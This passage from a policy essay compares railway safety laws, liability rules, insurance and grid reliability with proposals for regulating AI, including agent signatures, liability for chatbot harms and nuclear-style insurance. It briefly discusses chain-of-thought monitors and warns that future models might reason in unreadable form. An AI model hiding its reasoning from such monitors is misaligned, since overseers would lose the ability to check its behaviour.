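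The act described what a coupler had to do without naming a make. Two incompatible automatic couplers could both have met that description, so Congress was relying on the engineers' earlier agreement. Congress wanted only one dimension fixed, the height of the drawbar, which carries the coupler. It invited the railways' association to choose a height within 90 days and told the ICC to choose one if the association did not.

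The railways missed the deadline. The ICC extended it twice, and the coupler and brake rules came fully into force only on 1 August 1900, more than seven years after the act. The act required a "sufficient" number of power brakes, which was too vague to enforce. In 1903 Congress instead required power brakes on half the wagons in a train and let the ICC raise that share. The ICC raised it to 75 per cent in 1905 and 85 per cent in 1910.

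Railways also had to keep the equipment in working order. In 1904 federal inspectors found 312 defective wagons in every 1,000 they examined. By 1911, McChord reports, the rate had fallen to 45 in every 1,000.

### Armagh and the British act of 1889

Britain's law followed a single accident. On 12 June 1889 an excursion train full of Sunday school children stalled near the top of a long slope outside Armagh, in Ireland. The company's official on board decided to divide the train and take it on in two parts. The driver could apply the train's continuous brake along its whole length, but it worked only while the pipe between the vehicles was connected. Once the crew divided the train, only a hand brake and some stones under the wheels held the rear ten vehicles. These vehicles ran back about a mile and a half and hit the next train.

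The Board of Trade's official report of 8 July, *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889*, recorded 78 dead and 260 injured. Major-General Hutchinson, who wrote it, blamed several decisions by the official in charge. He also concluded that an automatic brake, which applies itself if the brake pipe separates, would in all probability have prevented the collision.

The Board had been urging companies to fit such brakes since 1877. In June 1889, according to Hansard (the official record of parliamentary debates), 18 per cent of the rolling stock in England still had no continuous brake and another 22 per cent had one that did not meet the Board's conditions. In Scotland 40 per cent had none.

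The UK Parliament's *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* became law eleven weeks after the accident. It let the Board order any company to adopt, by a set date, the block system on passenger lines, which Captain Tyler had recommended after the Clayton Tunnel collision; interlocking on those lines, a mechanism that stops a signalman from setting points and signals that conflict; and continuous brakes on passenger trains. The Board could allow exceptions, and a company could issue new debt at up to 5 per cent interest to pay for the work.

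Like Congress, Parliament specified what the equipment had to do. A brake had to act at once and apply itself if its connection failed, but a company could choose the make. In the debate recorded in Hansard for 2 August, one member wanted the wording broad enough to cover future inventions. Another thought passengers would be safer in the long run if officials did not choose equipment at all. The companies used their freedom to keep two incompatible systems, one using a vacuum and the other compressed air, so carriages that ran over both kinds of line needed both kinds of brake.

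The first version of the bill had also covered couplings, but on 23 July the minister, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, dropped those clauses because of what Hansard records him calling "very large and persistent opposition". One member blamed the owners of private wagons more than the railway companies. Another, Francis Channing, proposed a cheaper rule that would in practice have spread the coupling pole, which let a man work from the side of the train. According to Hansard, Channing withdrew it after Hicks Beach said that he was bound by his pledges. Channing was still asking for a coupling law in 1899.

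Parliament therefore required the equipment that a company could usefully install on its own, since passenger trains mostly used one company's track and carriages. It dropped the one device that everyone would have had to install. Goods wagons had many owners, each of whom would have had to pay, and Parliament, unlike Congress, did not make a railway responsible for every wagon it hauled.

British officials later defended the decision. The International Labour Office's 1920s study *Automatic Couplings and the Safety of Railway Workers* quotes the chairman of a 1908 committee, who doubted that the small number of coupling accidents justified the expense. He also feared accidents during the changeover, when wagons with old and new couplings would run together. Most of Europe reached the same conclusion, and most of its goods wagons still have hand-worked couplings.

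### Deaths on American and British trains

Aldrich gives death rates for both countries. The rows for remaining causes below come from subtracting the listed causes from the total.

| Deaths per thousand trainmen | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, coupling | 1.73 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| US, braking | 3.25 | 2.44 | 2.03 |
| US, remaining causes | 3.54 | 2.81 | 4.54 |
| US, all causes | 8.52 | 6.45 | 7.35 |
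| Britain, coupling | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Britain, remaining causes | 3.32 | 2.39 | 1.47 |
| Britain, all causes | 4.26 | 3.22 | 2.21 |

Between 1889 and 1901, American trainmen's deaths from coupling fell by 55 per cent and from braking by 38 per cent. Together, these two causes killed 2.17 fewer trainmen per thousand. But deaths from other causes rose by 1.00 per thousand, so the total fell by only 1.17 per thousand, or 14 per cent.

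The footnotes weaken this calculation somewhat. "Braking" means falls from wagons and blows from overhead obstructions, whatever the man was doing at the time. The coupling and braking figures for 1889 also have a mark with no explanation on Aldrich's page. They probably belong to 1893, in which case the 3.54 mixes two years. McDonald's yearly figures show 310 coupling deaths among 179,636 trainmen in 1893, the same 1.73 per thousand that Aldrich gives for 1889, and they match Aldrich's coupling rates for 1895 and 1901 exactly.

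If the true death rates from coupling and braking in 1889 were a combined 1.00 lower, the rate from other causes did not rise after that year. That rate did rise from 2.81 in 1895 to 4.54 in 1901, and neither figure is in doubt, but 1895 was a depression year, with less traffic and presumably less danger. At the least, the new equipment did not reduce deaths from other causes.

The depression also makes the coupler look better than it was in its first years. In McDonald's figures, the steepest fall in coupling deaths, from 1.73 to 1.13 per thousand, came between 1893 and 1894, when most wagons still had the old device. The rate later fell further, but it was back up to 1.06 in 1904, when the law was fully in force. The longer record is stronger evidence that the coupler helped. Coupling injuries, which are far more numerous than deaths and so vary less by chance, fell from 49 per thousand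 trainmen in 1893 to 11 in 1908. McChord counts 333 coupling deaths per million vehicles in 1893 and 87 in 1911, although the railways were by then moving 2.7 times as much freight.

British trainmen worked without automatic couplers, yet by 1901 coupling killed them at almost the American rate. The rates are close partly because they cover different jobs. The British figures cover guards, brakemen and shunters, whereas the ICC's statistics for 1903, reprinted in *Railway Accidents*, also include engine drivers and firemen. Those men rarely coupled wagons, so including them lowers the American rate. Even so, American trainmen were still more than three times as likely as British ones to die at work, and coupling explains almost none of that difference.

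Aldrich attributes the gap to traffic, track and signals. American railways carried mostly freight, which was more dangerous for crews than passenger work. Traffic was thin and wages were high, so companies built cheaply and installed few signals, and trains often collided or derailed. In the five years to 1911 the ICC recorded 61,806 collisions and derailments, which killed 4,163 people. Bills to require block signals came before Congress in every session from 1905, but none had passed by 1913. British railways had far more signalling, and the act of 1889 made the companies that lagged behind catch up. This may also have helped crews on goods trains, which often ran on passenger lines. However, the death rates start in 1889, so the act's effect cannot be separated from an earlier trend.

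The new equipment may have added to some of the other dangers. McChord thought that trains could not have become so heavy without automatic couplers and air brakes, and he counted the savings from heavier trains as a benefit of the law. The average American train carried 184 tons of freight in 1893 and 383 in 1911. McChord also acknowledged that longer trains and crowded tracks brought new risks. The law solved the coordination problem, and the railways used part of the gain to raise productivity.

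### The price of a safer model

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro as a safety measure. The resulting loss of capability is unusually easy to see. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the change lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent.

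Moonshot alone bears that loss. Companies that test their own networks for weaknesses want the same skills from a model that attackers do, and some of them may choose a competitor's model. The public benefit depends on the competitors, because a criminal who finds Kimi less helpful can switch to any equally capable model whose developer kept the material. The case therefore combines the coupler's problem with the harder one.

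The drawbacks of removing the material seem to have been tolerable. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that a month later the model led all open-weight models on a general index of ability. However, a general index would not show whether Moonshot lost security customers, and this is only one model. For a company that publishes its weights, removing the material before training has the advantage that every copy lacks the knowledge, although someone with the right data could probably restore part of it by further training.

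Moonshot's previous model scored 33 per cent on the same test. The new model is much better at hacking even after the removal, so this step slowed the increase in danger but did not reverse it.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Three leading American developers have written the lone adopter's problem into their safety frameworks.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, and it must announce the adjustment publicly. It also promises not to add meaningfully to the overall risk of severe harm, and to remain more protective than the other developer.

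Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) has fewer conditions. It describes its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, on the grounds that they protect society only if all relevant developers provide similar protection. Whether the company adopts them may depend on whether others do.

Anthropic has changed its position the most. The first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The February 2026 version dropped that commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

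This reasoning is sound if the payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma. But it also suits the companies, and each decides for itself whether its competitors' safeguards are good enough. One careless developer could give all the others a reason to relax their safeguards. OpenAI's condition that it stay ahead of the other developer would slow this decline, and its promised announcement would let outsiders notice it. American railways had a better option, because a company that had fitted power brakes could refuse wagons without them and so did not have to choose between falling behind its competitors and removing its own brakes.

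### A coupler for AI

The coupler was well suited to a law because everyone could see what was killing railway workers, and engineers had tested a remedy and agreed on its form. Few AI safeguards come close to meeting those conditions. Moonshot's step of leaving out certain material is hard to turn into a general rule, because developers have not agreed on what to leave out and the same material also helps defenders.

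A better candidate is a digital signature that identifies an AI agent to the websites it visits. If only one agent in ten carries a signature, a website's operator can infer little from a missing one. If nearly all lawful agents carry one, the operator can restrict unsigned automated visitors, as a railway with safety equipment could turn away a wagon without it. With a signature, the Philadelphia police could have recognised that the false tip sent through their website in July 2026 came from an AI model, and they would have known which company to call. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its web requests in 2025. Signing costs little and does not reduce a model's abilities, so a deadline might be enough to get most developers to adopt it.

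The duty could fall on cloud companies as well as developers, as Congress made railways responsible for other people's wagons. That would help with open models, whose developers cannot control the copies. Criminals would still leave the signature out, and a program that imitates a person is much harder to spot than an old coupler. The measure would not address most other dangers, such as a model that helps somebody design a weapon in a private conversation.

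The argument against requiring any single safety device for AI now is that the designs are still changing. The Master Car Builders took 21 years to settle on a railway coupler, and the states that legislated earlier got several incompatible ones. Monitors that read a model's reasoning are a similar candidate for premature legislation in AI. Many of the best current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use these automatic monitors to check it for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended more work on this method but warned that it was fragile, because future models might reason in a form that people cannot read. If they did, a law requiring such monitors would mandate something useless or discourage better designs.

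Legislators can reduce this risk by specifying a result, as both railway acts did, but loose wording causes other problems. Britain's act led to two kinds of brake that did not work together, and the American act required brakes on a "sufficient" number of cars, which nobody could enforce. The American rule worked best after 1903, when Congress set a minimum that inspectors could count and that the ICC could raise without a new law. A rule on agent signatures could likewise begin by requiring signatures on a set share of each company's automated traffic, and leave the format to engineers.

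## Deciding who pays for harm

When legislators made couplers and brakes compulsory, they decided what railways had to install. Liability law instead lets the company decide but makes it pay for some of the resulting harm. How well this works depends on whether a company pays only when it was at fault, who has to prove what, whether damages are capped, and whether the company must carry insurance.

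Under a fault rule, which lawyers call negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula, under which a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the probability of the accident times the loss. If a signal would remove a 1 per cent chance of a $50,000 collision, a careful railway should spend up to $500 on it. A company that does what a court would expect avoids liability, so it has little reason to do more or to run fewer trains. Under strict liability, the company pays however careful it was, so it benefits from any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, including one that no judge has considered. Victims may take less care if they know someone else will pay, so most strict regimes reduce or refuse payment to people who caused their own injuries.

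If the burden of proof is on the victim to show what went wrong inside a machine, its maker gains by keeping few records, whereas a maker that has to clear itself will want good ones. A cap on damages makes the worst case predictable, which helps a company find insurance, but the company saves nothing by preventing losses above the cap. Compulsory insurance ensures that there is money for victims, but it encourages safety only if the insurer can identify careless customers and charges them more.

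### Farwell and the fellow-servant rule

In October 1837 Nicholas Farwell, an engine driver on the Boston and Worcester Railroad, lost his right hand when his train ran off the line at a switch that another employee had set wrongly. He sued the railway for $10,000 and lost, although a passenger hurt in the same accident could have recovered damages. In *Farwell v. Boston & Worcester Railroad* (1842), Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw of Massachusetts adopted what became known as the fellow-servant rule, under which an employer does not pay when one worker's carelessness injures another.

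Shaw reasoned that workers accept the ordinary dangers of a job in return for their wages, and that they are well placed to watch one another and report carelessness. Farwell's side objected that an engine driver cannot supervise a switchman, but Shaw saw no practical way to draw a line between departments. The objection was a good one, because on a railway one worker's mistake often injures another who was miles away when it happened. Unless an injured worker could prove careless hiring, the rule gave the company little financial reason to choose its switchmen well or give them enough rest.

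Employers had two other strong defences. A worker who knew about a danger and stayed in the job had "assumed the risk", and a worker who was even slightly to blame usually recovered nothing. Aldrich cites surveys from about 1900 in which only around half of the families of fatally injured workers received any money, and the average payment was about half a year's pay.

Congress weakened these defences for railways in the Federal Employers' Liability Act of 1908 (FELA), after the Supreme Court struck down a broader version. An injured railway worker still had to prove negligence, but a fellow worker's negligence now counted as the company's. A worker who was partly to blame received less instead of nothing, so someone with a $4,000 injury who was a quarter at fault could collect $3,000. A railway that had broken a federal safety law, such as the one on couplers, could no longer argue that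 the worker had assumed the risk. Aldrich roughly estimates that a death now cost a railway $2,000, up from perhaps $200.

### Compensation without fault

Other employers moved to workers' compensation, a system that had begun in Germany. An injured worker receives a fixed share of lost wages without having to prove that anyone was at fault, and usually gives up the right to sue for more.

| | Must the worker prove fault? | Payment for total disability | Insurance |
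|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1884 | No | Two-thirds of wages, after 13 weeks on sickness benefit | Compulsory, through employers' associations |
| Britain, 1897 | No | Half of wages, up to £1 a week | Optional |
| American states, from 1911 | No | Commonly half to two-thirds of wages | Usually compulsory, unless the employer could show it was able to pay |
| US interstate railways, 1908 (FELA) | Yes | Full damages, less the worker's share of the blame | Optional |

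New York passed a compensation law in 1910, but the state's highest court struck it down in March 1911 in a case about a railway switchman. Forty-four other states passed compensation laws between 1911 and 1921. Aldrich explains that businesses liked the predictable costs and hoped for less labour strife, while unions expected more certain benefits for their members. Workers on interstate railways stayed under FELA, which still covers them.

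Accident rates fell in many places. In American steelmaking, deaths per million hours worked fell by about two-thirds between 1910–13 and 1937–39, and injuries by almost three-quarters. Injury rates in manufacturing as a whole fell by 38 per cent between 1926 and 1939. Large companies set up safety departments, fenced off machinery and required workers to wear hard hats. Aldrich credits the higher cost of accidents with starting this change, but not with all of the improvement. Accidents also fell because electric motors replaced dangerous belts and shafts, lighting improved, and fewer workers were new to their jobs. To separate these causes, the economist James Chelius compared states that changed their laws at different times. He found that deaths from machinery fell after a state adopted compensation.

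In coal mining, by contrast, the economist Price Fishback found that death rates rose after American states made employers pay more for accidents. Most miners were paid by the ton, so time spent propping up the roof cut into their earnings. If compensation made an injury less ruinous, some may have spent less time on the props, and mine owners would have struggled to notice because miners worked in separate underground rooms where supervisors rarely saw them. Small firms also improved less than large ones. Insurers could not learn much from a small firm's few accidents, so they charged it roughly the same premium whatever its record.

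Germany had a similar problem because its employers' associations grouped firms by industry, and a firm's contribution depended mostly on the whole group's accident record. The economic historians Timothy Guinnane and Jochen Streb concluded that the system compensated workers well but did much less to limit the growth in accidents, because a firm that made its own factory safer saved little. The associations' safety rules, which bound every member, worked better, and Guinnane and Streb think using them more consistently would have prevented accidents sooner.

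### Accidents without a culprit

German officials who classified the serious accidents of 1887 attributed more than two-fifths of them to the general dangers of the work. Negligence suits could do nothing about these accidents because nobody had been careless. Even where somebody had made a mistake, a lawsuit tended to identify only that mistake and not causes such as the long shifts that the ICC found behind many collisions.

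An employer that pays for every injury has a reason to shorten shifts if doing so costs less than the injuries it would prevent. Its competitors face the same charge, so it is less likely to lose business by being careful. No-fault compensation could therefore address structural causes of injury that lawsuits mostly missed. But it did so reliably only when a firm's insurance premium depended on its own injury record or when somebody imposed safety rules on the whole industry. The railways complicate the case for no-fault schemes, since their employees' death rate fell steadily after 1910 under FELA, which still required proof of negligence. The tenfold rise in the amount railways paid for a death may have mattered as much as the legal basis for payment.

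Workers' compensation also depended on facts that are usually easy to establish. An employer knows who works for it, and a crushed hand is plainly a work injury. If a teenager becomes more depressed over a year of talking to several chatbots, it is hard to tell whether any of the chatbots caused the decline, or which company should pay. A no-fault scheme for AI would be easier to run for injuries with an obvious cause, such as a robot striking a warehouse worker.

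### A telegram about wool

Telegraph companies persuaded the courts to let them pay very little for their errors. In June 1887 Frank Primrose, a wool dealer in Philadelphia, sent his agent in Kansas a telegram in private code, using the word "bay" to report wool he had already bought. In Morse code the letters "a" and "u" differ by a single dot, and the telegram arrived with "buy" instead. The agent bought wool, and Primrose lost more than $20,000. In *Primrose v. Western Union* (1894), the US Supreme Court allowed him to recover only $1.15, the price of the telegram.

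Western Union printed the limit on the back of its telegraph form. For an extra 50 per cent of the price, it would have had the message repeated back to check it and then accepted liability of up to fifty times the charge. Primrose could also have insured the message. At the form's rate of 2 per cent for long distances, cover for $20,000 would have cost $400.

The court's reasoning made some economic sense. Western Union charged by the word and could not know that a message of odd words was worth $20,000. If it had paid such losses in full, people sending birthday greetings would have paid higher rates to cover wool dealers who skipped the repeat. Senders knew what their messages were worth, and the cap encouraged them to pay for a repeat when accuracy mattered. But the cap also meant that a wrong dot cost the company only $1.15, so the incentive to train operators better had to come from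 customers' complaints and from competitors.

Electricity suppliers gained similar protection, often through terms that a regulator had approved along with their prices. The reasoning is weaker there because the victim may have no precaution available comparable to having a telegram repeated. Julius Strauss, aged 77, had been offered none when he fell on the dark basement stairs of his apartment building during the New York blackout of July 1977. A jury in another case had found the supplier, Consolidated Edison, grossly negligent. The state's highest court nevertheless rejected Strauss's claim against the company in 1985, because his landlord was the customer for the lighting on those stairs and the judges worried about making one company answerable to millions of people.

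Some sellers of AI agents now put the risk on the customer in much the same way. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves its clients to bear losses caused by its AI agent. A client could check each action beforehand, as Primrose could have paid to have his message repeated, but that would remove much of the benefit of using an agent.

### Chatbots in American courts

American plaintiffs have mostly had to rely on older law when suing over chatbots. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for the company in May 2025, partly because Walters had not shown negligence. The judge reasoned that making OpenAI pay simply for offering a tool that makes mistakes would have been strict liability.

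Megan Garcia had more success with product liability, which covers defects in a product as well as the care its maker took. In 2024 she sued Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to chatbots modelled on fictional characters and celebrities, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. The company argued that its chatbots' output was protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to dismiss the case on that ground at that early stage, and let Garcia pursue claims about the app's design. No jury decided whether the design was defective, because Character.AI agreed in early 2026 to settle five families' cases, including Garcia's, according to *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN story reprinted by Egypt Independent.

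The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued, among other things, that Raine had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms. Railways in Farwell's time also defended themselves by blaming the people who were injured. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI cut short the safety testing of GPT-4o to release it ahead of a Google product. If that is true, the failure was partly due to competitive pressure. A large award would make OpenAI more careful and warn its competitors, but a court hearing one family's case cannot set a minimum testing period for the whole industry.

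After the lawsuits, Character.AI added pop-ups that directed users to mental health resources, and later stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Regulators and senators were also pressing the company, so the changes can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone. A teenager who lost access could still use a general chatbot from a larger company.

### Europe's two directives

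The European Union has gone further towards strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), replaces a 1985 law and explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Models released earlier generally stay under the old rules, but substantially modifying one later, even through a software update, counts as a new release.

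A victim must prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the harm, but does not have to show that the developer was careless. This could be almost as hard as proving fault when nobody fully understands how a model works, so the directive makes proof easier in several ways. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule designed to prevent that kind of harm. Failing to include a legally required log also leads to a presumption of defect, which gives developers a good reason to keep records. If the science is too complex for the victim to prove the case fully, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the harm, is likely. The company can still rebut any of these presumptions.

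A company cannot limit its liability to the victim by contract, as Western Union could, and national governments cannot cap it. A developer that controls a product's updates remains responsible for defects they introduce. The developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. This defence may be important for AI because developers regularly find behaviour they did not expect. It fails if published research had already described the problem, even if the company did not know about it.

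The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses, discrimination or invasions of privacy. A small business could not claim under it if an AI agent deleted its accounts, and neither could a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring program. Both would need another law or a contract. Courts will also have to decide how to treat a chatbot's bad advice, because the directive counts software, but not information, as a product.

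In 2022 the Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, which might have helped the rejected applicant. It would have kept the requirement of fault but made fault easier to prove. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* reports that it would have let courts demand evidence from AI providers and, under some conditions, presume that a provider's fault caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in October 2025 because it thought governments were unlikely to agree. One of the Parliament's committees had called it premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

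The argument resumed a year later, when Socialist and Green members asked for a new liability law and Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, said that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Act can lead to fines, but these do not compensate people who have been harmed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has floated his own liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves.

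### Damage larger than the company

All these rules depend on the company being able to pay. Suppose a developer has assets of $1 billion and one of its models has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. A safeguard costing $60 million a year would halve that chance. For society, the safeguard is worth buying because it reduces the expected damage by $100 million a year (1 per cent of $10 billion).

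The developer, however, can lose only the $1 billion it has. An accident would bankrupt it and leave the victims uncompensated for the other $9 billion of harm. The safeguard therefore saves the developer only 1 per cent of $1 billion, or $10 million a year. Even under strict liability with no cap, a company that cared only about money would not buy it. A negligence rule gives the developer a slightly stronger incentive. The safeguard would count as reasonable care, so a developer that bought it would escape liability altogether and save $20 million, but that is still far less than the safeguard costs.

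Compulsory insurance changes the calculation if the insurer checks whether the safeguard is in place and lowers the premium when it is. The table leaves out the insurer's costs and profit, and assumes that the law caps the developer's liability at the amount insured.

| Strict liability with | Developer's yearly saving | Worth $60 million? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance, $1 billion of assets | $10 million | No |
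| $5 billion of insurance | $50 million | No |
| $7 billion of insurance | $70 million | Yes |
| $10 billion of insurance | $100 million | Yes |

Here any cap above $6 billion is high enough. But if the insurer cannot tell whether the developer has installed the safeguard, installing it does not lower the premium, and the developer saves nothing at any level of cover.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

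Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Lawsuits were not the only cause, since computing for its chatbots cost $10 million a month in 2025, while its revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs "coupled with" potential liabilities from litigation and its dealings with regulators.

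Character.AI may have little left for victims. The company reported assets of between $50 million and $100 million, and more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The winning bids were just over $32 million for the platform and $20 million from Disney for a licence and some other assets, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (The Character.AI Team, 2026). Only $24.7 million of the larger bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). A judge is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

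Character.AI has asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows, according to the court notice in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (The Character.AI Team, 2026). This is normal in such sales and usually raises more money for creditors, because few buyers want to inherit lawsuits. But a new owner can then keep earning money from the chatbots, while people allegedly harmed by them before the sale have to claim against whatever the old company has left. That money generally goes first to secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy. Nobody has yet said what injured users will receive.

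Character.AI had once been worth far more. In 2024 Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed the company's technology, bought out its investors and rehired its founders. There is no sign that anyone arranged the deal to avoid lawsuits, and Garcia had not yet sued. But it shows that a company's value can pass to others before anyone sues. Garcia also sued Google, which joined the settlement, so the early claimants had a much richer defendant than Character.AI.

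The new EU directive only partly deals with this problem. It allows but does not require member states to create compensation funds for victims of insolvent companies, preferably without public money. It also does not require developers to insure themselves.

### The nuclear model

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes copying the liability rules for nuclear power. Frontier developers would be strictly liable for a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that caused or could easily have caused catastrophic losses. The law would cap this liability, require developers to insure against it, and make it exclusive, meaning that victims could claim only from the developer. Bankruptcy already limits what a company pays, so Trout argues that a cap well above a developer's assets, backed by insurance, would make more money available than unlimited liability without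 insurance, even though a cap sounds like a favour to the industry.

Trout also expects insurance to correct a bias in the market, where the developers that move fastest are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger. A yearly premium would charge them for that risk before anything went wrong. Insurers would probably have to pool their money to cover such large losses. Because they would no longer be competing, they would have more reason to fund safety research and share advice. Nuclear insurers in the United States already work this way and send specialised engineers to inspect power stations.

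The American nuclear liability regime began with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Private insurers could then offer only $60 million of coverage per reactor, so the government promised another $500 million. Reactor owners have since taken over most of the government's part by agreeing to pay after a serious accident at any American plant, and total coverage is now about $16 billion. Each owner therefore has a financial interest in how well the others run their reactors. This is one of the few liability arrangements designed around a shared risk. It would suit frontier AI developers, since pressure from competitors to move faster could contribute to an accident at one company.

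The model may not work as well for AI, partly because the cap may be too low. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that compensation and clean-up outside the Fukushima plant would cost more than 13 trillion yen, which was over $100 billion at the time and several times the American limit. But Japan had no cap, and the operator still needed a state rescue. Trout suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful. But if an activity carries risks of that size, doing less of it may be the right response.

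Insurance was only part of what made nuclear power safe. Trout praises the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry body that inspects plants and once helped force out two executives who had ignored its warnings. Plant owners founded it in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island and 22 years after the Price-Anderson Act. Nuclear inspectors also work with fixed sites and stable designs, which an AI insurer would lack.

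Exclusive liability could also weaken other companies' incentives to prevent harm. The four cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 involved a testing partner's configuration error. If a similar error led to a catastrophe, the partner would owe the victims nothing, although Anthropic could demand a contribution through its contract. When a criminal uses an open model that thousands of people have modified, the original developer may be the only insured party but have no control over the copy. Trout leaves the largest, uninsurable risks to government schemes and does not present insurance as a substitute for regulation. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has suggested that courts could also address uninsurable risks by awarding punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to an uninsurable disaster, so that a developer pays for the danger while still solvent.

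### Insurers' exclusions

Insurers are now excluding generative AI from liability policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for it in January 2026. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that by that summer there were 2,369 records of such exclusions in force and no replacement coverage from a state-licensed insurer. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that the exclusions are spreading through general liability policies and policies that cover professional mistakes.

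Many other policies do not mention AI. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that this omission could lead to disputes over claims. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad AI exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Doyle has a commercial interest, since brokers earn money by arranging cover, but his concern is reasonable. If an architect uses AI to help produce drawings and a balcony collapses, it may be very hard to tell whether the AI caused the loss.

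The exclusions of AI from insurance policies are understandable while insurers have few past claims to learn from and one faulty model could produce thousands of claims at once. But an insurer that excludes AI saves no money when a customer uses it more safely, so it lacks the incentive that led New York's fire insurers to write wiring rules.

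## Preventing failures that spread through a network

AI's insurers worry that a single fault could harm thousands of people. Electricity and telephone companies have long faced the same danger from what engineers call cascades, in which a failure at one point in a network causes failures at others, which cause more in turn.

### Three lines into a city

Suppose three identical power lines supply a city that needs 240 megawatts (MW). Each line carries 80 MW and can safely carry 100. An overloaded line heats up and sags, so each line has a relay, a device that disconnects it if it exceeds its limit. Lightning disables one line. The city still needs 240 MW, so the other two lines now carry 120 MW each. Their relays disconnect them, and the city loses power.

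An inspector who examined the three lines that morning would have passed them all, because each was running at 80 per cent of its limit and every relay worked. But the city was using 240 MW and any two lines could carry only 200 MW, so it could not survive the loss of one. Grid engineers use the N-1 rule to prevent this. It requires that the system always be able to survive the loss of its most important single part.

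| City's demand | Each line carries | Each remaining line after one fails | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 MW | 60 MW | 90 MW | Supply continues |
| 240 MW | 80 MW | 120 MW | Whole city loses power |
| 240 MW, with 40 MW cut off at once | 80 MW | 100 MW | Five-sixths of demand still supplied |

The last row shows why operators sometimes deliberately cut off customers, which is called load shedding. They must then prepare the system for another failure, because with two lines left the city could survive one only if it used no more than 100 MW. American rules gave operators 30 minutes to do this.

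Spare capacity costs money, and much of the benefit goes to other companies. An owner who runs a line close to its limit earns more from it and shifts part of the risk to neighbouring companies. A more careful owner can still lose power when a neighbour's lines fail. The problem is therefore structural by the one-agent test.

### The voluntary council

Something very like this example happened on 9 November 1965 to five lines carrying power towards Toronto from a generating plant in Ontario. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), which also reviewed earlier blackouts, a relay disconnected one line when its load exceeded 375 MW, a setting the operators did not know about. The other four lines disconnected within 2.5 seconds. The failure spread through Ontario and the north-eastern United States, and 30 million people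 lost power for up to 13 hours.

In 1967 Congress considered but did not pass a bill that would have given the federal government power over the reliability of the electricity grid. In 1968 the utilities set up their own body, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). It wrote rules for running the grid and relied on peer pressure and self-interest to get companies to follow them. After a blackout cut off nine million people in New York in 1977, Congress allowed the government to propose standards, but only voluntary ones. According to NERC's chronology, the government never used this power.

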